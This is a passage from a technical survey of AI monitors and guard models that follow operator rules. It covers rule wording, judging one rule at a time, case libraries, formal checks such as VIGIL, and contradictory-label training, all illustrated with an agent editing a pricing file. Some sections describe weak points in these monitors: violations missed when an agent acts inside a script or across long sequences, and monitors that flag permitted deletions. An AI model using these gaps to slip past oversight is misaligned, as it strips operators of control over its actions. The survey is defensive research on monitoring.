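Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists a model's results on each kind of test and details such as the number of reruns and how the researchers treated unreadable answers. The card also combines the results into a Policy Invariance Score. This score is less helpful for measuring adherence because it reflects whether verdicts changed in the right direction but not how many changed, so a judge that changed one verdict correctly could score as well as one that changed a hundred. The ranking of the judges also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

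The company should therefore repeat the audit with its own rules and keep the results for each rule separate. If it saw only the overall false alarm rate of 40%, it might tell the monitor to flag less. That could reduce the needless flags on /scratch, but the monitor already misses a third of the forbidden edits to rates.csv and would probably miss more.

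## What improves adherence without retraining the monitor?

Once an audit has shown which rules a monitor gets wrong, an operator can often improve its verdicts without retraining it. The operator can rewrite the rules, give the monitor fewer of them at a time, add examples, or move part of the checking to ordinary software. Most of the evidence on the first three methods comes from models that judge text, while the studies of software checks used records of agents' actions.

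### Writing a testable rule

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write policies for the company's two open models that label text under a supplied policy. OpenAI prepared it with ROOST, which builds open-source safety tools, and recommends that a policy have four parts:

- Instructions on what the model must do and how it must answer.
- Definitions of the key terms.
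- Criteria for what violates the policy and for what doesn't.
- Four to six short examples near the boundary, some on each side of it.

In its guide, OpenAI also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and tells operators to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and when to send a case to a person. This advice comes from experience running moderation systems, and the guide reports no experiments that test it.

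Suppose the company's first draft of its pricing rule was "Pricing data is sensitive, so changes to rates.csv should generally have approval." A monitor can't tell from this whether renaming the file is a change, what counts as approval, or when an unapproved change is acceptable. Here is a version that a tester could check:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definitions | An "edit" is any action that changes, renames, moves, replaces or deletes rates.csv, or that sends a changed copy of it to the billing server. An "approved ticket" is one that asks for this edit and has the status "approved" when the edit takes place. |
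| Violation | Any edit for which the task cites no approved ticket, however small the change. |
| Permitted | Reading or copying the file. Any edit for which the task cites an approved ticket, however large the change. |
| Precedence | This rule overrides the permission for deletions in /scratch. |
| Referral | If the record does not show the ticket's status, send the action to a reviewer. |
| Examples | The agent corrects one digit and the ticket is awaiting approval: violation. The agent sets every price to zero, as an approved ticket asks: permitted. |

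Both examples are conflict cases, because the monitor's training probably inclines it toward the opposite verdict. Conflict cases are the most useful examples to include, but the operator then needs different ones for testing.

This one rule takes perhaps 200 tokens. Based on early testing, OpenAI recommends 400 to 600 tokens for a whole policy, although the models can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000. A company with thirty rules written this carefully would far exceed the recommended length.

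OpenAI also found that each additional policy in the prompt causes a "small but meaningful" loss of accuracy. In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), which covers both of these models, the company reports tests with several policies at once, in which a text counts as correct only if the label is right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and the general-purpose models from which OpenAI trained them about 32%. This scoring is strict, since a model that got 86% of its labels right would score only about 47% with five policies. OpenAI gives neither the number of policies nor a score for one policy at a time, so these figures don't show how much each extra policy reduces accuracy.

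The guide recommends asking the model to cite the rule it applied and give a short reason, so that it reasons more carefully. But OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented policy language, so an operator should use software to check that the cited rule exists.

### Judging one rule at a time

An operator with a long specification can split it up and ask about one rule per call. Zhang and colleagues tried this on SafePyramid, where the model normally reads a whole policy and lists every rule that a chatbot broke. They instead had the model judge one rule per call, then combined the verdicts into a list. They also organised the relevant parts of the policy for each call beforehand, so the model didn't have to search for them.

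The table shows how the models' rule matching rates (in percent) changed. The rate is the average of the exact-match score and three more lenient versions of it.

| Model | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 56.8 → 65.3 | 12.1 → 64.7 | 2.1 → 27.2 | 23.6 → 52.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 55.7 → 58.3 | 8.8 → 53.4 | 0.9 → 21.9 | 22.5 → 44.5 |
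| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 → 64.5 | 56.8 → 69.9 | 32.9 → 32.1 | 54.2 → 55.5 |

When the models judged one rule at a time, the larger guard model was about as good as GPT-5.5 on single rules and only about five points behind on the other two kinds of policy. So the guard model can judge a rule nearly as well as a frontier model when it doesn't have to find and combine the rules. GPT-5.5 could already find and combine rules fairly well, so it had less to gain from judging them one at a time.

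This is encouraging for AI control, since trusted monitors are often smaller models. But the two models with large gains belong to the same family and had similar training. The researchers gave three other small guard models only the one-rule test, and these models averaged 27.6%, 6.5% and 0.6%. Splitting up the policy doesn't help much if a model can't judge a single rule.

GPT-5.5 gained 13 points on exceptions and conditions but lost six on single rules, so its average gain was small. The cause of the loss is unclear. GPT-5.5 refused fewer cases in the one-rule test (2.1%, compared with 7.9% in the other test), so its one-rule score may include some harder conversations that the other score left out.

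The method needs many more calls, because it uses one per rule for each action. A monitor that checks 1,000 actions a day against 30 rules would need 30,000 calls, each of which includes the record of what the agent did. OpenAI keeps costs down by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model should assess. The company with the pricing rule could likewise apply that rule only to actions that involve rates.csv, but a filter that searched for the file name could miss edits made by a script.

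False alarms also add up. If each call wrongly flags a permitted action with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ calls flags it is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A monitor that checks 30 rules in separate calls, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would flag 26% of permitted actions if its errors were independent. Keeping the total at 1% would require a rate of about 0.03% per call. Errors on the same action probably overlap, so the real total would be lower, but an operator should measure it for the whole set of rules.

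### Do the other rules in the prompt change a verdict?

A model's verdict on one rule often depends on which other rules are in the prompt, though it shouldn't. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent had models grade answers against lists of criteria, one criterion at a time and then all together. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all of its verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%.

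Random variation can't explain this, because the models' results matched at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a test unchanged. The effect also grew with the number of criteria. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, its joint and separate scores differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones changed scores too.

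A company that adds a rule about backups might therefore change how its monitor applies the rule about rates.csv. Separate calls prevent this, but they don't guarantee better verdicts. On the medical conversations, Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference judge, GPT-4.1, slightly more often when it judged the criteria separately (83.0%) than together (81.5%). The two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged the criteria together, perhaps because related criteria helped them understand what to look for. The researchers also trained models to resist the interference.

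An operator could split the rules across several calls without giving each rule its own call. Rules that modify each other, such as the ban on edits to rates.csv and its ticket exception, have to stay in the same call. Unrelated rules, such as the one about /scratch, can go in another.

### Spending more computation on each verdict

More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most when it had to combine rules. Zhang and colleagues gave it whole policies and compared a low reasoning setting with a very high one. With more reasoning, the matching rate rose by 5.5 points for policies with exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points for invented frameworks, but hardly changed for single rules. Reasoning therefore seems to help with some of the same difficulties as splitting up the policy.

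Agent harnesses also improved adherence modestly. These are programs, such as Codex and Claude Code, that let a model work through a task in several steps and check its intermediate results. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.7's average matching rate from 55.2% to 60.4%. GPT-5.4 gained about two points with either harness. Claude Opus 4.7's exact-match score rose only from 38.0% to 40.4%, so the harness mostly brought its lists closer to correct without making them exact matches.

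These were all strong models, and a small trusted monitor might make poor use of the extra steps. Reasoning also adds a delay, which matters if the agent has to wait for a verdict. It can also make a monitor more lenient, as it did with Claude Code's classifier, so an operator should check both kinds of error even where the average improves.

### Labelled examples can preserve an old rule

An operator can keep a large store of labelled cases and retrieve the most similar ones for each new action, instead of writing a few fixed examples. Mishra and colleagues did this with the protest, violence and manifesto datasets, adding between 8 and 20 labelled texts to each prompt. Compared with using the codebook alone, adding the examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on violence and from 0.404 to 0.551 on manifestos, but by only 0.019 on protests. Random examples lowered the scores,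 so the gains depended on choosing similar ones.

But the higher accuracy doesn't show that Mistral was using the definitions more, because it could have got most of the gain by copying the labels of each text's retrieved neighbours. The researchers also tried giving each text the most common label among those neighbours, with no language model in the final step, and this recovered 93% of the gain on violence and 75% on manifestos.

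The researchers then swapped the definitions of two categories in each dataset. They kept the text of the examples the same and either left the labels alone or changed them to match the new definitions. The table shows F1 under the new definitions alongside the original score.

| Model and dataset | New definitions, old labels | New definitions, matching labels | Original definitions and labels |
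|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B, violence | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, violence | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |

Examples labelled to match the new definitions brought every score close to its original level, except Mistral's on protests. Examples with old labels shifted the verdicts back towards the old meanings. These outdated examples seem to be worse than none, since Llama did better on protests and violence with only the new definitions, although that result comes from a separate portion of the data.

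Suppose the company used to accept any ticket for an edit to rates.csv but now requires an approved one. Its store may contain dozens of edits that the monitor correctly passed under the old rule while their tickets were still awaiting approval. If the company changes the rule but not those labels, the monitor will receive the new rule along with several examples that contradict it.

### A case library that carries the policy

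A more extreme approach removes the written policy from the decision and puts it entirely into the labels. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a system called CaseLaw, which they built at the social network Xiaohongshu. It handles a new post in four steps:

1. A trained model extracts the main claim, the topic and the phrases most likely to matter, word for word.
2. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.
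3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each case that is similar enough, by a threshold set for that case, casts a vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.

If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person. Moderators change the policy by editing the labels and thresholds of the affected cases.

The researchers tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women, with four levels of risk. They then added exemptions that changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. The figures below are precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four levels.

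| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also retrieves cases | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Model with retrieved cases whose labels stay the same | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Model with the policy and no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |

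The fine-tuned model dropped about 12 points, fairly close to what we would expect if it had kept applying the old policy. Class-RAG fell just as far even though its library can be edited, perhaps because training had fixed its decision boundary to match the old policy.

CaseLaw adapted well, but the change required a lot of relabeling. If the affected posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels, which human experts had supplied. The model that had only the written policy did not get these labels. Lu and colleagues call the method training-free because policy updates need no training, but they first trained the extraction model on 100,000 annotated posts.

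Precedents are also a poor fit for rules that depend on one small fact. An edit to rates.csv with an approved ticket looks much like the same edit with a pending ticket, so the most similar cases may include both, and the vote could go either way. Precedents suit rules whose boundary is hard to describe but easy to recognise from similar cases.

### Turning rules into software checks

If a rule can be stated exactly, ordinary software can apply it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates written rules into formal ones and a program then produces the verdict.

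VIGIL converts an agent's tool calls into an ordered list of events, each with its action, arguments and result. Claude Opus 4.6 translates the written rules into logical statements, using only actions and values that appear in the list. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, then tests each rule against the events. If the next action would break a rule, VIGIL can block it and report the rule and event responsible.

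The ticket rule would become a condition on every event $e$:

$$\text{edit}(e) \wedge \text{file}(e) = \text{rates.csv} \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{e' \prec e} \big(\text{approve}(e') \wedge \text{ticket}(e') = \text{ticket}(e)\big)$$

In words, if $e$ edits rates.csv, an earlier event $e'$ must have approved the ticket that $e$ cites. Approval of an unrelated ticket doesn't satisfy the condition, and neither does a ticket still awaiting approval or one approved after the edit.

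The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 records of agents whose instructions included rules of this kind. It caught 69 of the 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs, for an F1 of 92.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, judging from the rules and the full record, raised 5 false alarms but missed 24 violations, for an F1 of 76.8%. The researchers say the missed violations depended on timing or order. The same model translated the rules for VIGIL, so it was evidently better at writing a rule down formally than at applying it to a long record.

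VIGIL and the judge scored almost the same on AgentDojo, at 94.2% and 94.1%, where most violations are visible in a single action. So VIGIL's advantage is largest for rules about sequences of actions. The main test also favoured VIGIL somewhat, because the researchers chose rules that could be checked against a record and left out ambiguous ones.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, split monitoring between a language model and a program. At each step, the model answers simple factual questions, such as whether the agent has delivered a package. The program tracks the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and after each step rewrites it to leave only what the agent still has to do or avoid. In three simulated environments, small models that only answered the factual questions matched or beat much larger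 models that judged the whole record.

Giving the judges a correct list of events did not reliably help them, which suggests that their difficulty was in reasoning about order. The comparison favors the formal method, though, because the correct answers came from the same logic program with perfect labels. In a separate test on artificial records, models had to decide whether one event followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled this well, but their accuracy fell as the number of rules grew and, when the rule was more complex, as the events got further apart.

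Alamdari and colleagues' method might reduce the influence of a monitor's prior, although they don't test this. A question like "Did this command change rates.csv?" doesn't mention harm. In an earlier experiment, models adapted better to new definitions when they sorted requests into neutral classes than when they judged safety.

### Which rules can't become software?

One of VIGIL's misses shows a limit of this approach. An agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rule required a check between the two steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so VIGIL's record contained only the command that started it. The maintenance agent could also use a script to change rates.csv without the change appearing in the record.

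In one false alarm, the written rule covered "bulk" changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped that word, and VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake when it overlooked qualifiers in SafePyramid. With a formal rule, a person can at least find the mistake and correct it once. An operator would have to save the corrected translation, because VIGIL's prototype translates the rules again for each run. Reusing it would also be faster, since translation took about four of VIGIL's 4.4 seconds per record.

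Some rules don't translate at all, because a program can't directly check that a price change "looks reasonable" or that a report is of good quality. Alamdari and colleagues note that vague descriptions of behaviour are hard to express in temporal logic. VIGIL marks a clause as unsupported if it refers to something the record doesn't contain. It also assumes that an event missing from the record never happened, so if a manager approves a ticket by phone, VIGIL will treat the edit as unapproved.

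### Choosing a remedy

The audit can point to the likely cause of an error, and the cause determines which remedy to try first:

| Cause | Sign in the audit | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is ambiguous | Reviewers disagree about the correct verdict | Define the terms and add examples on both sides of the boundary |
| The monitor lacks a fact | The verdict becomes correct when the tester adds the fact | Put the fact in the monitor's input |
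| The monitor loses track of the rules | It applies a rule correctly alone but not within the full specification | Judge related rules in small groups, or allow more reasoning |
| The monitor confuses the order of events | Errors increase with the number of steps between events | Turn the rule into a software check |
| The prior overrides the rule | The verdict stays the same when the rule is reversed, although the monitor has the facts and can follow neutral rules | Add examples that match the rule, or replace the safety verdict with a factual question |

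The last remedy, matching examples, has the least direct evidence. It made models rely less on the familiar meanings of category names when they sorted political texts, but nobody seems to have tested it on a monitor that flags actions an agent is permitted to take.

The company may not need the monitor's approval for the deletion in /scratch. A program can follow any links, confirm that every file is inside the directory and allow the deletion, so the monitor's prior can't affect the decision. But the monitor would no longer examine these deletions and couldn't notice if another program was still using one of the files.

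## Can a monitor be trained to follow any specification it is given?

Better wording, labelled examples and software checks do not change the monitor's training. An operator could also retrain the monitor, but ordinary fine-tuning has a mixed record. It often changed fewer verdicts in the tests by Barreto and colleagues, and it strengthened the usual meanings of category names when models sorted political texts. In AutoMonitor-Bench, it made a monitor miss more of a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training data. In all these cases, each training item had one correct label, so a model could learn the labels without using any rules.

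Several newer methods change the rules during training, so that a model has to read them to get the label right.

### What a model learns from a single policy

Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under one SafeEditBench policy at a time and tested it under all five. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the correct answer, or reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. The scores are F1, except at level 1, which uses accuracy.

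| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, level 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, level 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Supervised, level 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, level 1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement, level 4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
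| Reinforcement, level 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Level 1 permits every image, so "safe" was the right answer to every training example, and the model could get them all right without reading the policy. After supervised fine-tuning at this level, it called everything safe, so it found no violations under the other four policies.

The other results are milder than Piao and colleagues suggest. After training at level 5, the supervised model lost only seven points at level 1 and one at level 2, although they describe the drops at these levels as severe. Supervised training at level 4 raised the level 1 score by 15 points and lowered the level 5 score by 12, as we would expect if the model had mostly become less likely to flag.

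Reinforcement learning hurt performance under the other policies less, but the model also learned less from it. After training at level 1, the model still flagged half of the images that level 1 permits. The researchers' best model on this benchmark, trained with reinforcement learning on edited pairs of images, averaged 49.4 across the five policies, versus 48.7 for the untrained model. So a training method can avoid overfitting to one policy without making a model much better at following others.

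Training on a fixed policy can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions of any kind. QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard model, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training but averaged 36.0 on four general visual question tests, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 56.9. In one example, QwenGuard-7B was asked how many cars were approaching and told to answer with a single letter, but it returned a safety assessment of the street. A monitor with this problem is unlikely to apply a new specification well.

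### Giving the same text opposite labels

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a method called contradictory example training. CoPE is a model with 9 billion parameters that reads a content policy and a text, then answers 0 or 1. The researchers built its training data in these steps:

1. They wrote a moderately strict "seed" policy for each of seven areas, such as hate speech and drug sales. Each policy had a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
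2. They checked that the wording was clear. A language model rewrote the policy in different words, and an automatic labeller built on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same texts. The researchers reviewed only the texts on which the two sets of labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets matched with an F1 above 0.9. They call this binocular labelling.
3. They wrote four variants of each seed policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict.
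4. In some areas, they made three to five further variants of each policy by changing one definition, for example by taking a group off the list of protected groups. This turned one seed policy into about 15 to 25 policies.
5. They labelled the same texts under every variant and combined the results into one set of examples, each with a policy, a text and a label.

They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on these examples. The same text could be labelled 1 under one policy and 0 under another, so a model that memorised one verdict per text would sometimes be wrong.

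How often it would be wrong depends on how evenly the policies divide. If a text appears under $n$ policies and $k$ of them forbid it, a model that ignores the policy can be right in at most

$$\frac{\max(k,\; n-k)}{n}$$

of the cases. With 20 policies, that is 50% if ten forbid the text but 90% if 18 do. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that a model could not succeed through memorisation, but this is only true of texts on which the policies disagree a lot. A graphic threat that nearly every policy forbids still rewards a model for memorising the verdict.

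A model could also learn to respond to a policy's general strictness, because the variants in step 3 become stricter or looser throughout. The variants in step 4 make this harder because they change one detail and keep the rest word for word. However, the researchers made them for only some of the areas.

The method also needs clear policies. If a policy forbids "offensive content" without defining it, a model can do well by relying on its general sense of what is offensive. The researchers therefore left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many rules for agents are suitable, including the one about rates.csv if the record shows the ticket's status.

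The F1 scores below are in percent. A dash means that the researchers either left out the guard model because the area was outside its fixed categories or reported no score for it.

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaGuard3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
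| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o in every row, at a small fraction of its size. The researchers say they also evaluated violent threats and drug sales, but give no scores for either.

Most of these tests gave CoPE an advantage. In all but the outside dataset, the correct labels came from the same process as CoPE's training labels, so CoPE could have learned the labeller's habits along with the policies. Binocular labelling also misses any error the labeller makes under both wordings. On the outside dataset, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o, and LlamaGuard3, which has fixed categories, was one point behind.

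The test used texts and policy variants that were absent from training. But Chakrabarti and colleagues report no score for flip pairs and did not train a comparison model on the same texts without the contradictions. Their results show that a small model can become good at this kind of moderation, but not how much of the improvement came from the contradictory labels.

### Forcing a gap between two scores

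PolicyShiftGuard provides a more direct test. Song and colleagues trained this image model in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, for their flip-pair benchmark.

In the first stage, the model saw 3,000 examples, each with an image and seven policies. It had to answer "false", or "true" with the number of the policy that the image violated. The researchers shuffled the policies and changed their numbers so that the model couldn't learn, for instance, that the third policy was usually the one that mattered.

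The second stage used 1,908 matched pairs. Both halves of a pair have the same image, but one has a policy that forbids it and the other has a policy that permits it. Besides training the model to give the right answer to each half, the researchers penalised it if its two scores were too close together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(q^{+}) - s(q^{-})\,]\big)$$

Here $q^{+}$ is the image paired with the forbidding policy, $q^{-}$ is the same image paired with the permitting policy, $s$ is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", and $m$ is the gap the researchers want between the two scores.

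Suppose $m$ is 1, and the model gives an image a score of 2.0 under the forbidding policy and 1.6 under the permitting one. The gap is 0.4, so the loss is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and training pushes the scores further apart. Once they reach 2.4 and 0.9, the gap is 1.5 and the loss is zero. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both policies, so its loss stays at 1 however well it recognises dangerous images.

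The pair loss isn't enough by itself. If the model flags everything that scores above 0.5, it will flag both halves of a pair scored 2.4 and 0.9, even though the loss is zero. So the researchers kept the other parts of the training, which reward the right answer to each question separately.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's Policy Shift Score on each half of the benchmark, starting with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

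| 7B model | Policies like those in training | New policies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| After the first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| After both stages | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the average came from the first stage. The second stage raised the score on new policies by 13 points but lowered it on familiar ones by 9. An operator who expects to rewrite the rules often might accept that tradeoff. For the 3-billion-parameter model, though, the score on new policies fell from 52.2 to 50.5 after the second stage.

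Shuffling the policies had mixed effects too. It raised the 7B model's average F1 after the first stage by seven points but lowered the Policy Shift Score on new policies by almost ten. Without shuffling, that score was about 67, so plain supervised training on varied policies came within about three points of the full recipe. The researchers repeated their evaluations but not their training runs, so a three-point difference could be due to chance.

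Song and colleagues also ran the second stage without the pair loss, and the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. This was below the 72.9 it reached after the first stage, so training on the pairs as separate examples was worse than skipping the second stage. They conclude that matched pairs are essential for stable adaptation, but this test kept the pairs in the data and removed only the loss term that compares them, so it supports using the loss but doesn't test the choice of data.

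Reasoning before answering did not help the trained model, although it had helped an untrained model on the same benchmark. A version trained to reason had an average F1 of 64.6 after both stages.

### A verdict that never changed during training

The 7B model reached 15.3% accuracy under the identity-verification policy, which suggests a limit to what this kind of training teaches. The policy can be followed, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.0%.

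The questions apparently all show images that the policy forbids because they contain no identity document or bank card. Qwen3.5-2B, which allowed almost everything on this half of the benchmark, scored 0% on them. PolicyShiftGuard therefore let through about 85% of the images it should have blocked.

The four privacy policies in the training data cover social sharing, street photography, property listings and product reviews. They all forbid images because of something in them, such as a passport or a phone number, and none forbids an image because something is missing. A landscape photo was therefore acceptable under all four. The model could memorise that verdict, even though the verdict on a clear face changed from one policy to another.

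If this explanation is right, contradictory labels teach a model to consult the policy mainly on matters where the training policies disagree. Suppose the company trains its monitor on specifications that differ on whether to allow deletions, price edits and changes to backups. It then adds a rule that every price edit must be logged afterwards. An agent breaks this rule by failing to do something, and a monitor that has only flagged actions may well overlook the violation.

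### Conversations and agent records

Text guard models offer a broader test, because their developers can write far more rules than anyone has written for images. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Typical rules prohibit a company's chatbot from giving discounts or discussing religion. The researchers combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write a conversation for each.

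GPT-4o then labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules more reliably. DynaGuard, however, had to learn to give one verdict on the whole policy. This is a practical way to make training data for a small monitor, since the expensive step of judging each rule separately happens only once.

The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1 on it, compared with 60.7 for Qwen3-8B without that training and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Guard models trained on fixed categories scored much lower, with LlamaGuard3 at 13.1 and WildGuard at 20.9.

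The researchers also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on different kinds of data and tested it on both custom rules and ordinary harmful content. The scores are F1:

| Training data | Custom rules (DynaBench) | Harmful content (WildGuard test) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Safety datasets only | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Custom rules only | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Equal mix, with more supervised examples | 71.8 | 74.5 |

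Safety training greatly improved the model's detection of harmful content but hardly helped it follow custom rules. Training on custom rules improved both, even though those rules included no standard safety categories. Some of the improvement on harmful content depended on learning to reason. When trained on labels alone, the model scored 53.2 on harmful content, while its score on custom rules was about the same as with reasoning.

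DynaGuard also helped on tasks unlike its training data, in which a model must follow precise instructions about the form of its answer. Ministral-8B followed the instructions in 57.3% of these tasks at first, and in 63.8% when it could revise its answers using DynaGuard's explanations. Explanations from three other guard models produced no improvement.

But these are still conversations with chatbots. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 examples that consist mostly of agent records, under policies of up to 100 rules. They altered the examples in three ways:

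- They changed a permission, threshold or exception and kept the record the same.
- They kept the policy and changed a fact in the record, such as whether the agent had authorisation or refused to act.
- They reordered the rules, renamed their identifiers or added rules that the agent hadn't broken, none of which should change what counts as a violation.

They then tested AdaGuard and DynaGuard on each other's benchmarks. The table gives miss rates and false alarm rates in percent, calculated from the published precision and recall. They trained AdaGuard-8B from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

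| Model | Agent test: missed | Agent test: false alarms | DynaBench: missed | DynaBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 74 | 8 | 98 | 0 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 21 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 27 | 45 | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 42 | 25 | 9 |

Each trained model raised far more false alarms on the other's test than on its own. AdaGuard's false alarm rate rose from 3% on its own agent test to 21% on DynaBench, and DynaGuard's rose from 9% on DynaBench to 45% on the agent test. Each model was also more accurate than the other on its own test, AdaGuard by 89.5% to 64.1% and DynaGuard by 80.1% to 76.8%. DynaGuard's results on conversations would therefore have been a poor guide to its performance on agent records.

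DynaBench is probably a fairer test of AdaGuard on new rules than AdaGuard's own test set, which came from the same process as the training data. Feng and colleagues kept related variants out of that test set, but they don't say that its rules were new. GPT-5.2 was 83.1% accurate on DynaBench, higher than either guard model. The researchers say their results do not establish transfer to arbitrary policies.

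Reinforcement learning added little to AdaGuard's accuracy on agent records, which rose from 88.4% to 89.5% for the 8B model and fell slightly for the 4B model. So most of the improvement came from the supervised examples, though no experiment separated the effect of the altered policies from that of having more agent records.

*UniGuard* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that such gains generalize widely. Adding written policies to the training data of a small guard model raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with policies from the same domain. The model improved only slightly on two other benchmarks, including DynaBench.

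After Li and colleagues deleted the violated rule, DynaGuard-8B still flagged most of the cases it had flagged before, so a good score on DynaBench does not show that a verdict depends on the rule. Several small guard models did poorly on SafePyramid even when Zhang and colleagues gave them one rule at a time.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Training can also address the narrower problem of rules that interfere with one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* does this without human labels, relying on the fact that a model's verdict on a single criterion is very stable when the prompt contains no other criteria.

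The model first judges an answer against a full list of criteria, and software splits its explanation into one part per criterion. A "teacher" then reads each part with only that part's criterion in the prompt. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the model's own recent versions, so it has no special knowledge. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers also shuffle the criteria and add irrelevant ones for the model to practise ignoring.

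This table shows how often every verdict on an answer was the same whether the model judged the criteria together or separately, before and after training:

| Model | Scientific questions | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 59% | 22% → 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 52% | 34% → 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% → 42% | 36% → 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% → 34% | 8% → 18% |

The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. After training only on scientific questions, Qwen3-14B gave the same verdict both ways on 82.0% of the criteria in a general set of instructions, up from 72.2%. On medical conversations, the figure rose from 87.4% to 89.0%.

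Making verdicts more consistent did not always improve them. On medical conversations, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's less often after training (73.1%, down from 77.3%), while Qwen3-14B's agreed slightly more often. Since the model is its own teacher, it can only learn to reproduce the verdicts it would give to each criterion alone. The method therefore suits a monitor that loses track of its rules, but not one whose prior overrides them. If a monitor flags every deletion in /scratch even when the rule permitting them is the only one in its prompt, this training will teach it to keep doing so when it has the full specification.

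### Should a monitor obey a bad specification?

Chakrabarti and colleagues write that a policy's wisdom makes no difference to their training, as long as the policy is clear. A model trained perfectly in this way would enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one. They worry most about governments, and cite a count of at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They suggest a licence that forbids uses such as mass surveillance, but admit it would be hard to enforce.

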